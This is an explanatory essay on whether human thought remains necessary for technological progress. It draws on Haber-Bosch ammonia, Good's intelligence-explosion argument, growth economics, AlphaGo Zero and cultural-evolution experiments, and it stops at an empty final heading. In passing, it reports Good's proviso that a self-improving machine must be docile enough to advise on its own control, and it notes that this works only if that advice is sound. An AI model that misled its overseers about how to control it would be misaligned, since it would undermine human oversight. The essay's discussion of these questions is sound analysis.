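# Is human thinking still necessary for technological progress?

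## What would it mean for human thinking to be necessary?

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do, including the scientific and mathematical knowledge behind it. Human thinking has so far contributed to almost all of it. People chose the problems, had the ideas, judged the results and, sometimes much later, figured out why something worked. Computers now do part of that thinking, and researchers disagree about how much of it people will still have to do. Some hold that human brains are the slow step in invention and that machine intelligence will bypass them. Others draw on cognitive science and the history of technology to argue that human judgement and understanding remain central to making new things and to overseeing the machines that help make them.

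People on both sides use "necessary" to mean at least five different things. The meanings are easier to tell apart when applied to a real invention.

### The stages of an invention

The stages of innovation are roughly choosing a problem, having an idea, testing it, judging the result, building something that works at full scale, and spreading it. Synthetic ammonia, the starting point for most artificial nitrogen fertiliser, went through all these stages in Germany in the early twentieth century.

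The problem was an expected shortage of usable nitrogen. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can take up, and farmers got much of it from Chile saltpetre, a mined salt. In *Award ceremony speech*, Ekstrand (1920) put the world's yearly use at 500,000 tons of nitrogen or more and reported that European experts expected the deposits to run out in the foreseeable future. Air is mostly nitrogen, so finding a way to capture it was worth a great deal of effort. Deciding which problem, experiment or result deserves effort is research judgement, which researchers also call taste.

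The chemist Fritz Haber based his idea on the reaction N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃. This turns four volumes of gas into two, so high pressure pushes it towards ammonia. The reaction is too slow to be useful at low temperatures, but high temperatures shift the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. A practical process therefore needed high pressure, moderate heat and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Haber's first tests, from 1904, used iron at about 1,000°C and produced only traces of ammonia. Later, with Robert Le Rossignol, he worked at around 500°C and 150 to 200 atmospheres. Their apparatus made about 250 grams of ammonia an hour per litre of reaction space with iron as the catalyst, and considerably more with uranium or osmium.

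In 1908 Haber took his findings to BASF, then Germany's largest chemical company, which had to decide whether they justified building a factory. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalled that the performance of osmium and uranium as catalysts decided the matter for the company. But neither metal was suitable for factory use, because the world's supply of osmium was only a few kilograms and traces of oxygen or water ruined the uranium.

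Carl Bosch, who ran the project, then had to build a working plant. His team carried out some 20,000 tests, with 24 small reactors running day and night for years, and arrived at cheap, stable catalysts based on iron. The first two production tubes burst after 80 hours. The team suspected nitrogen, but a microscopic study of the steel showed that hydrogen had seeped into the wall, stripped out the carbon and left the metal brittle. Bosch solved the problem by separating the wall's two jobs. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, a strong outer jacket bore the pressure, and holes drilled in the jacket let the seeping hydrogen escape before it could damage the jacket. The building stage therefore needed a new idea as well as its own tests and judgements, so the stages are better seen as kinds of work than as steps in a fixed order.

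BASF began building its factory at Oppau in 1910. By 1931, 14 countries had the Haber-Bosch process (Palmær, *Award ceremony speech*, 1931). The ammonia went into explosives as well as fertiliser (Borchers, *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*).

Academics tend to set the endpoint earlier. *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) also lists six stages, but they are stages of research and end when the researcher communicates the findings. Haber's work is complete by that point, but most of Bosch's has not begun. Whether a machine could "do research" may therefore be a much narrower question than whether it could invent.

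### Five senses of "necessary"

People may be necessary to get a **result** at all. This is the plainest sense: without human thought, there would be no synthetic ammonia.

People may instead be necessary for **speed**. Bosch recalled that his team had a broadly correct idea from the start of why mixed catalysts worked, and that it helped the search a good deal. A machine that tried mixtures blindly might eventually have found the same catalyst, in which case the team's thinking would have saved years without being indispensable. People can also slow progress when they are the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of a whole process, because speeding up the other steps then gains little. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2007* (2007) compares such a step to one slow traffic light that brings a whole city to a halt.

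Setting the **aim** is a separate role, which means deciding what a technology is for. The same ammonia can be made into fertiliser or explosives, and its chemistry doesn't determine which. Another role is **control**, or oversight, which means checking, correcting or stopping what a machine does. Bosch put his first production tube in a reinforced concrete chamber far from the busy parts of the works, because escaping hydrogen tends to catch fire. Even if a plant can run well by itself, its neighbours may still want somebody on hand who can shut it down.

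Last, progress is partly meant to bring **understanding**, which means knowing why something works well enough to explain it, adapt it and see where it fails. Bosch's team could explain its ammonia catalysts only after many years of study, and the details of the reaction could not be worked out until vacuum equipment from the semiconductor industry became available in the 1960s. The chemist Gerhard Ertl then let nitrogen settle on a clean iron surface and added hydrogen. The more hydrogen he added, the fewer single nitrogen atoms remained, so the hydrogen had to be reacting with separate atoms rather than whole nitrogen molecules. He also found that splitting the nitrogen molecule is the slowest step, and he showed why potassium improved the catalyst, as engineers already knew it did. Farmers lost little by the wait, but for anyone who counts explanation as part of progress, the progress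 was incomplete for half a century.

### Three strengths of the claim

Each of these five claims has three versions. A person may be necessary *in principle*, because no possible machine could take over. A person may be necessary *given today's machines*, which could stop being true as machines improve. A person may also be necessary *by decision*, because people choose to keep the role whether or not a machine could fill it. The table lists the fifteen resulting claims, some of which are much more plausible than others.

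| People are necessary for | In principle | Given today's machines | By decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a result | No possible machine could reach it alone | Current machines fail without human help | People will not accept a result that no person worked on |
| speed | Any possible machine would be slower without people | Current machines waste time that a person's hunch would save | A rule requires human approval, so the work waits for whoever gives it |
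| the aim | Only people can supply aims worth serving | Current machines choose poor problems when nobody guides them | People could hand over the choice and prefer to keep it |
| control | No machine could safely check another without a person somewhere in the chain | Current machines make mistakes that only people catch | The law or an employer insists on a person who can stop the work |
| understanding | Nobody can understand a thing on someone else's behalf | Current machines explain their results too poorly for people to learn from them | A journal expects authors to understand what they publish |

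Each column needs different evidence. A single success by a machine working alone refutes the claim that such a result is impossible in principle without people, while a failure shows only what one machine could not do at the time. Tests of ability cannot refute a decision to require human thinking, but they can show that the decision has come to have serious drawbacks. The claim about results, at the top of the "in principle" column, is bold and could easily be false. The claim about understanding, at the bottom, is true almost by definition if people want to understand things themselves. The remaining question is whether progress has to include that understanding.

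Writers often combine several of these claims in one sentence. Al-Hashimi and Jennings, who both help to run British universities, argue that full automation of discovery is "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model", which joins a claim about what machines can do to a claim about what people should choose. They support the first claim by arguing that language models struggle to tell whether a research question is truly open or worth sustained work. They also report the objection that claims about what AI cannot yet do quickly become outdated. Their reply, which could hold even if full automation became realistic, is that more powerful systems only increase the need for human responsibility.

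Suppose an AI system designs a better ammonia catalyst without help. An engineer says chemists are no longer necessary, and a chemist replies that they are as necessary as ever. The engineer means that today's machines can get this result alone. The chemist may mean that nobody yet knows why the catalyst works, or that a person should answer for the safety of the plant. Both can be right, and more experiments on the catalyst would not settle the question. They really disagree only when they have the same sense, strength and stage in mind, for instance if one thinks current machines can choose the next problem well and the other thinks they cannot.

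### Two programmes for computing

Computer scientists were pursuing two different ambitions before most people had seen a computer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described one, to build machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. It asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle" be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a history of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, calls the goal "an artificial rival to human intelligence". It quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and the mathematician I. J. Good, who expected an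 ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make.

The other ambition was to extend human thought. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. This was a sample of one, as he acknowledged, but it suggested that technical work was held up by drudgery rather than a lack of insight. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he therefore proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers searched, calculated, plotted and ran simulations.

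Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only it could do. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added. In the terms used above, he held that people were necessary given the machines of his day but doubted that they were necessary in principle.

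From 1962 Licklider directed the computing office of ARPA, the US defence research agency, and AI research received extraordinary support. Grudin finds it ironic that a psychologist "not convinced by the vision" was so central to funding it. Licklider's 1960 paper suggests that he mostly doubted how soon the vision would be achieved. It is hard to be sure, though, because he presented his concession about machines partly as a way to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts.

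Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that a person's effectiveness depends on a whole system, made up of the person and the language, artefacts and methods in which they have trained, and is unlikely to be limited by intelligence. To show how much the artefacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he asked what would have become of bookkeeping or long written argument in a civilisation with no better pen. On this view, intelligence belongs to the system, so asking what the machine could do without the person is a little like asking what the pencil could do without a writer.

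Engelbart wanted people to understand problems better, as well as solve them better and faster. He saw no need to wait for more intelligent computers. He recommended that four to six people build tools for their own programming work and then use those tools to build better ones. The Dartmouth proposal had described a machine that would improve itself, but in Engelbart's plan people remain part of the process and become more capable each time they improve their tools.

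### The machines now in question

Today's leading AI systems descend from the Dartmouth tradition, although many people use them much as Licklider imagined. Most are built around a **language model**, an AI system that engineers train to predict text. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training software runs text through the network, compares its prediction of each next word or word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetition, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including answers to questions and computer programs. Developers then usually train it further to solve problems and follow instructions.

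Much of this later training is **reinforcement learning**. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method depends on a score that developers can trust. A computer can score a program by running tests on it, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to score whether a research problem is worth a year of someone's work. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues had already singled out problems for which a machine can test a proposed answer, and noted that trying every possible answer in order would solve them, but very inefficiently.

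**Lean**, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, supplies a score of this kind for mathematics. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Readers can then rely on a proof that none of them has followed, which matters for the proofs that AI produced in 2026. The program checks the theorem as written in Lean, so a person may still want to confirm that the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians had in mind.

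An **AI agent** carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search. Ordinary software runs the language model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, perhaps to run a simulation. The software executes it and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then writes the next instruction. In this way, an agent can propose a catalyst, test it in simulation and revise the proposal many times before anyone looks at the outcome.

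## Why do some people think human brains are the bottleneck?

An AI agent that designs and tests catalysts could also design and test better AI agents. The mathematician I. J. Good worked out where that might lead long before such agents existed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
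2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The better machines could do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

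The first such machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to improve its own design. From then on, people are unnecessary for further progress, and waiting for them only delays it. Good's proviso was that the machine would tell people how to control it, which works only if its advice is sound.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already predicted that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine before the century ended. He was wrong about the dates, but that doesn't affect his argument, which depends instead on some premises he didn't state.

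### Is design only thinking?

Good treated design as a purely intellectual activity. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, objects that new machines come from a large system of advanced tools and that human ingenuity is only one part of it. Computers already do calculations in that system that no person could do, and the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion. Bosch's ammonia plant fits this picture. His team learned that hydrogen would ruin the first production tubes because the tubes burst, though a cleverer designer might have predicted it.

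François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, wrote in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found this startling. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and who have computers but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI progress might speed up fiftyfold.

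If everything except thinking keeps its old pace, that guess of a fiftyfold gain requires thinking to take up about 98 per cent of researchers' work. If thinking takes up 80 per cent, the gain is only about fivefold. Yudkowsky expected the fast thinkers to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, so these figures are a rough guide. Much of his disagreement with Chollet is about how much of the work is thinking, which neither of them had measured.

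### One mind or a civilisation?

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person could build an ultraintelligent machine. Chollet built his main objection on this. In his view, the real problem-solver is a civilisation, which consists of billions of brains and the books, mathematics, computers and institutions they have accumulated over thousands of years. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and little knowledge to draw on, would have had few chances to use the gift. A machine could be cleverer than any living person but still far less capable than the civilisation that built it. In that case, it could not build another machine as good as itself, let alone a better one.

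The obvious reply is that many machines could work together. Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one, as long as they behave coherently. Good had made a similar point in 1962. He expected machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several", whereas human committees rely on slow speech. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But he thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one.

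Yudkowsky also pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. He concluded that people pool their intelligence badly, probably because speech carries so little information. A single game is weak evidence, and a chess move is harder to divide among many people than a research programme. Even so, Chollet's objection is much weaker when applied to a large population of machines that share what they learn, though it remains as strong for the parts of a civilisation that do no thinking, such as laboratories and factories.

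### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

An explosion also requires rapid improvement to continue. In the version the philosopher David Thorstad examines, the intelligence of artificial agents grows "at a rapidly accelerating rate". Good's premises don't guarantee this acceleration. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better than the original, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 percentage points and so on, so the machine keeps improving for ever but never becomes more than 20 per cent better than the original. If each redesign instead makes the machine 10 per cent better than its predecessor, its ability doubles about every seven redesigns.

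In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves but expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In the 2017 essay, he used science as an example, arguing that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, despite new tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy. He added that the world economy could not have grown exponentially if people had failed to get around its bottlenecks. Economists have since studied this dispute quantitatively.

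### The rising cost of ideas

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones points out that inventors must learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, there is more to learn. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which means working with others. The microprocessor, for example, began as Ted Hoff's idea, which he developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so the project needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, who did.

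Jones looked for this "burden of knowledge" in American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next. Cheaper communication could also have produced bigger teams, but it would not explain why inventors started later.

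*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, describes newer evidence that moving between fields is hard. The further researchers stray from their earlier work, the less likely they are to have a large impact, and this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A language model trained on text from every field has far more ideas to combine than any one researcher. Jones was more cautious about the rest of research, since a promising idea is often only the start of a project.

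Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the combined effect of whatever makes research harder. (This Jones is Charles, another economist.) They write long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so the count also reflects spending on equipment. Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they find that research effort across the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

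The second figure mostly follows from the first. If growth is steady, a 23-fold rise in research effort makes measured research productivity fall 23-fold. Growth slowed somewhat, which accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. An "idea" here also means a percentage improvement, so doubling the transistors on a chip counts as the same amount of progress whether it adds a few thousand, as in 1971, or billions, as today. The economists note that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

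Research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. Suppose that continues and the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year. After 26 years:

- research productivity is ½ × ½ = 0.25 of its starting level
- the number of researchers is 1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67 times its starting level
- the growth rate is 0.25 × 1.67 ≈ 0.42 of its starting level

An economy that began by growing 2 per cent a year would be growing by about 0.8 per cent. Holding growth steady would require doubling the number of researchers every 13 years, which means 16 times as many after 52 years. Human populations cannot keep that up for long. The strongest economic reason for calling people the bottleneck is that research needs ever more of them, and they take decades to raise and train.

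### What machine researchers would change

In the example above, keeping growth at its original rate after 26 years takes four times the original number of researchers, but people supply only 1.67 times the original number. If a machine can replace a person in every research task, machines must supply the remaining 2.33 times the original number, or about 1.4 machine researchers for each human one.

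Larger numbers call for a more careful calculation, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. Bloom and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call β, which measures how quickly research productivity falls as technology advances. A 1 per cent advance in technology lowers research productivity by about β per cent, so growth can hold steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate:

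long-run growth rate = growth rate of the number of researchers ÷ β

They estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for chips. Technology across the economy, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year. If machines suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by ten and the number then stayed fixed, growth would jump to 15 per cent and fall back to 1.5 per cent over about 18 years. By then technology would have advanced about as far as it would in 45 years at the old rate. If the number of machine researchers instead kept growing by 35 per cent a year, as the number of transistors on a chip has, the formula gives lasting growth of about 10 per cent a year.

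The same equation can test Good's assumption that improvements speed up further improvement. If the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology, growth speeds up when β is below 1 and slows down when β is above 1. On these estimates, machine researchers could set off something like an explosion in chip design, but growth in the economy as a whole would not speed up unless their number grew much faster than technology in general. That might happen, given how fast chips have improved.

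These estimates come from human research, and whether they apply to machines depends on why research productivity fell. One possible cause is what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. If that is the main cause, machines could avoid much of it, because developers can copy a trained model instead of training each one from scratch. If the main cause is that people made the easier discoveries first, machines will also be left with the harder ones. Both causes would produce a falling trend, so the trend alone doesn't show which is responsible.

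Other evidence suggests that the problem lies elsewhere. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked US firms' patents over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending is rising. Growth in a firm's patenting still predicts growth in its productivity about as reliably as before. The productivity growth that patents don't explain has declined. These findings don't overturn the earlier measurements, because a patent isn't the same as a percentage improvement in technology, but they weaken the inference from slow growth to a shortage of researchers. If a shortage of researchers isn't the cause, EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, millions of machine geniuses might fail to bring a boom, because things like the slow spread of ideas between firms would still hold growth back.

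### Slow brains and fast copies

Another argument comes from biology. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, and estimated that people perform them at around 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate for typing is the number of keystrokes per second multiplied by the information in each keystroke. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit, so someone typing ten letters a second produces about 10 bits per second. Only differences that change the text count, so pressing a key harder adds nothing to the rate. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an advanced brain implant might be no faster than making a phone call.

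The figure of ten bits per second, which is low compared with a computer's rate, measures how fast people settle the outcome of a task. It leaves out most of what the brain does along the way and doesn't measure how hard the outcome was to find. Bosch's team ran some 20,000 tests in its search for a catalyst. Naming one candidate out of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, which a person can supply in under a second and a half. The team needed years because it didn't know which candidate would work. The low rate matters more when people have to pass on what they know or read what a machine has written.

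Machines have advantages in speed, copying and parallel work. In 1962 Good expected electronic components to run about a million times faster than neurons. Thinking wouldn't speed up by the same factor, because a brain runs billions of slow components at once, and by 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel". Copying may matter more. Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI reply that each new human has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". Once a model has learned a field, its developers can run as many copies as their computers can handle.

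However, the copies may duplicate one another's work. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers open-ended tasks in two natural sciences and found that their hypotheses converged (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Economists already allow for duplication among human researchers. In one check, Bloom and colleagues assume that the output of ideas rises with the number of researchers to the power ¾, so doubling the researchers yields only 1.68 times the ideas. At that rate, a million researchers produce as much as about 32,000 would if none of their work overlapped. Identical copies might do worse, though even 32,000 tireless researchers would be a lot for one field.

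### When human knowledge gets in the way

Some AI researchers make a stronger claim, that what people know can hold machines back. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying. Later, search and learning, general methods that could use growing computing power, overtook the handcrafted programs. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had valued their own insight most. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

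The most striking case is the game of Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2017 that, after three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. After 40 days it beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version, 89 to 11.

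AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so these scores alone don't show that the human games had been a handicap. Silver's team made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

Silver and Sutton extended the argument to language models in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argued that a model trained on human text tends to inherit the limits of the people who wrote it. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events by spirits. Human ratings impose a similar limit if raters judge proposals before anyone has tried them, because the model gets no credit for good ideas that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton wanted AI agents to learn mainly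 by acting in the world and measuring the results.

Bisht and colleagues share part of this worry. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and 29 years later he received a Nobel Prize for it. They suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have dismissed the observation. But they also think language models have too little of another kind of human knowledge. Papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the tacit knowledge that people in laboratories pass on by practice because they cannot write all of it down. In a 2016 experiment they cite, a model trained on human records that included unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing the conditions for making new compounds.

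Go was also an unusually favorable test for AI, because its rules decide who has won and a simulated game is the same as a real one. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play 4.9 million correctly scored games in three days, while Bosch's team took years to run its 20,000 tests. Lean gives mathematicians a similarly dependable way to check proofs. But Bisht and colleagues note that simulating a new battery material can take hours and gives only a rough indication of whether it is stable, and trying to make the material can take months. Silver and Sutton proposed using measurements from the world as scores, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. A lower heart rate doesn't always mean better health, though, so their design lets the user's feedback change which measurements count.

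## Has technology advanced without anyone understanding why it worked?

AlphaGo Zero improved by trying moves and keeping what won. People have improved techniques in a similar way for thousands of years, often without knowing why they worked. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that much traditional technology developed this way. They study cultural evolution, in which people inherit skills and customs from one another, alter them slightly and pass them on, so that the more useful versions tend to spread.

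In one hypothetical case, an archer sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and its sinew is attached with a different plait. The archer copies all three features, although only the plait makes the bow shoot farther. If enough people copy the best bows they see, the better plait will spread without anyone knowing that it is the cause. An archer can also combine one maker's shape with another's plait and make a better bow than either of theirs.

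Trial and error works best with small changes. Close to an existing design, performance rises or falls roughly in proportion to the change, so a small random change has about an even chance of helping. A large random change to a good bow will usually ruin it. People who start with a decent bow can therefore improve it a lot by tinkering.

Boyd and colleagues also point to Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the Arctic ice at King William Island in 1846. Everyone on the expedition died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his crew. Franklin's men needed more than intelligence to survive, but this doesn't show how well the Netsilik understood their own tools.

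### Cassava and cyanide

The preparation of cassava, a starchy root, is the usual example of a technique that nobody understood. Bitter varieties release hydrogen cyanide when people eat them. Joseph Henrich describes the Tukanoan method, from the Colombian Amazon, in a book chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days before baking them.

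Boiling bitter cassava removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the traditional procedure, which takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day, is only there to remove the bitterness. She saves time by dropping the steps that seem unnecessary. Her family falls ill years later, when it would be very hard to connect the illness with the food. Henrich calls such steps "causally opaque", because the people who carry them out can't easily infer what they do. He thinks people in this position do better to trust tradition than their own reasoning.

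Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cooks copy blindly. The laborious early steps make the food less bitter and stop it from causing violent sickness, which is reason enough to do them. Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used, told them that the final wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that it takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste from the tradition itself, and suggest testing this by offering bread made with and without the wait to people from other cultures. On either account, the cooks got rid of the cyanide without knowing it was there, and the disagreement is about whether they had sensible reasons of their own.

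### The wheel experiment

Traditional techniques rarely come with a record of what their inventors were thinking, so Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory in Lille. In the experiment, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, students tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that the student could set at any of 12 positions. This allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels, about the number of catalyst tests Bosch's team ran.

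The wheel's moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass determine its speed. The moment of inertia, or how hard the wheel is to set spinning, is lower when the weights are near the axle. An unbalanced wheel can accelerate faster at the start if its centre of mass begins high up.

The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone except the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next person did. On the final attempt, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, while the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap in four handovers, even though each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels.

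To measure understanding, Derex's team showed each student ten pairs of wheels after the last attempt and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The first students in the chains scored an average of 4.60 out of 10, and the fifth scored 4.47. There were three answers to choose from, including "no difference", so blind guessing would score about 3.3. The students evidently knew something about wheels, but the fifth students seemed to know no more than the first.

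Another 14 chains could pass on a written theory as well. Speed rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only six got one that covered both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel could do, and they did worse on questions about it. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues found that inherited theories narrow people's search in this way whether or not the theories are accurate (*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, 2025). Sutton made a similar complaint, that researchers' own ideas held their programs back.

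### How much understanding counts?

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, reply that the wheel experiment set too high a standard for understanding. They think technological progress depends on "technical reasoning", the ability to work out what physical objects will do, usually without putting it into words. Someone cutting a tomato knows that the blade has to be sharp and hard compared with the tomato, but might struggle to explain cutting in physical terms. Such knowledge can be incomplete, or even wrong, and still help a person decide what to try. Derex's own team noted that the students in its experiment didn't place their weights at random.

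Osiurak and Reynaud also cite experiments in which chains of ten people built paper aeroplanes or wire towers. The members' scores on separate tests of technical reasoning were the best predictor of improvement along a chain. This is good evidence that reasoning helps, though it doesn't show that designs would have stopped improving without it.

Osiurak's team then reported a possible flaw in the wheel experiment itself in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The test of understanding offered three answers, but one of them, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those marks. The team built its own wheel in Lyon, removed that option, wrote longer tests and added a comparison group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with the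 wheel's speed.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the original kind of test were not clearly related to speed, but the theories that participants wrote became more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it measured how well people compare finished wheels, whereas the participants had been practising building them.

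Derex's finding that understanding did not improve therefore looks doubtful. His other finding, that people with incomplete and partly mistaken theories can get close to the best design, has held up better. The Gothenburg result also leaves open whether better theories or faster wheels came first, since people who inherit faster wheels have better evidence for a theory.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Researchers interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on their bows, and compared their beliefs about bow design with engineering results. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, says the findings suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding". Osiurak and Reynaud could accept this, since they never said the understanding had to be complete. According to Scientific American's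 *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex and his colleagues don't deny that human intelligence plays some role. The two sides still disagree about how large that role is.

### Steam before thermodynamics

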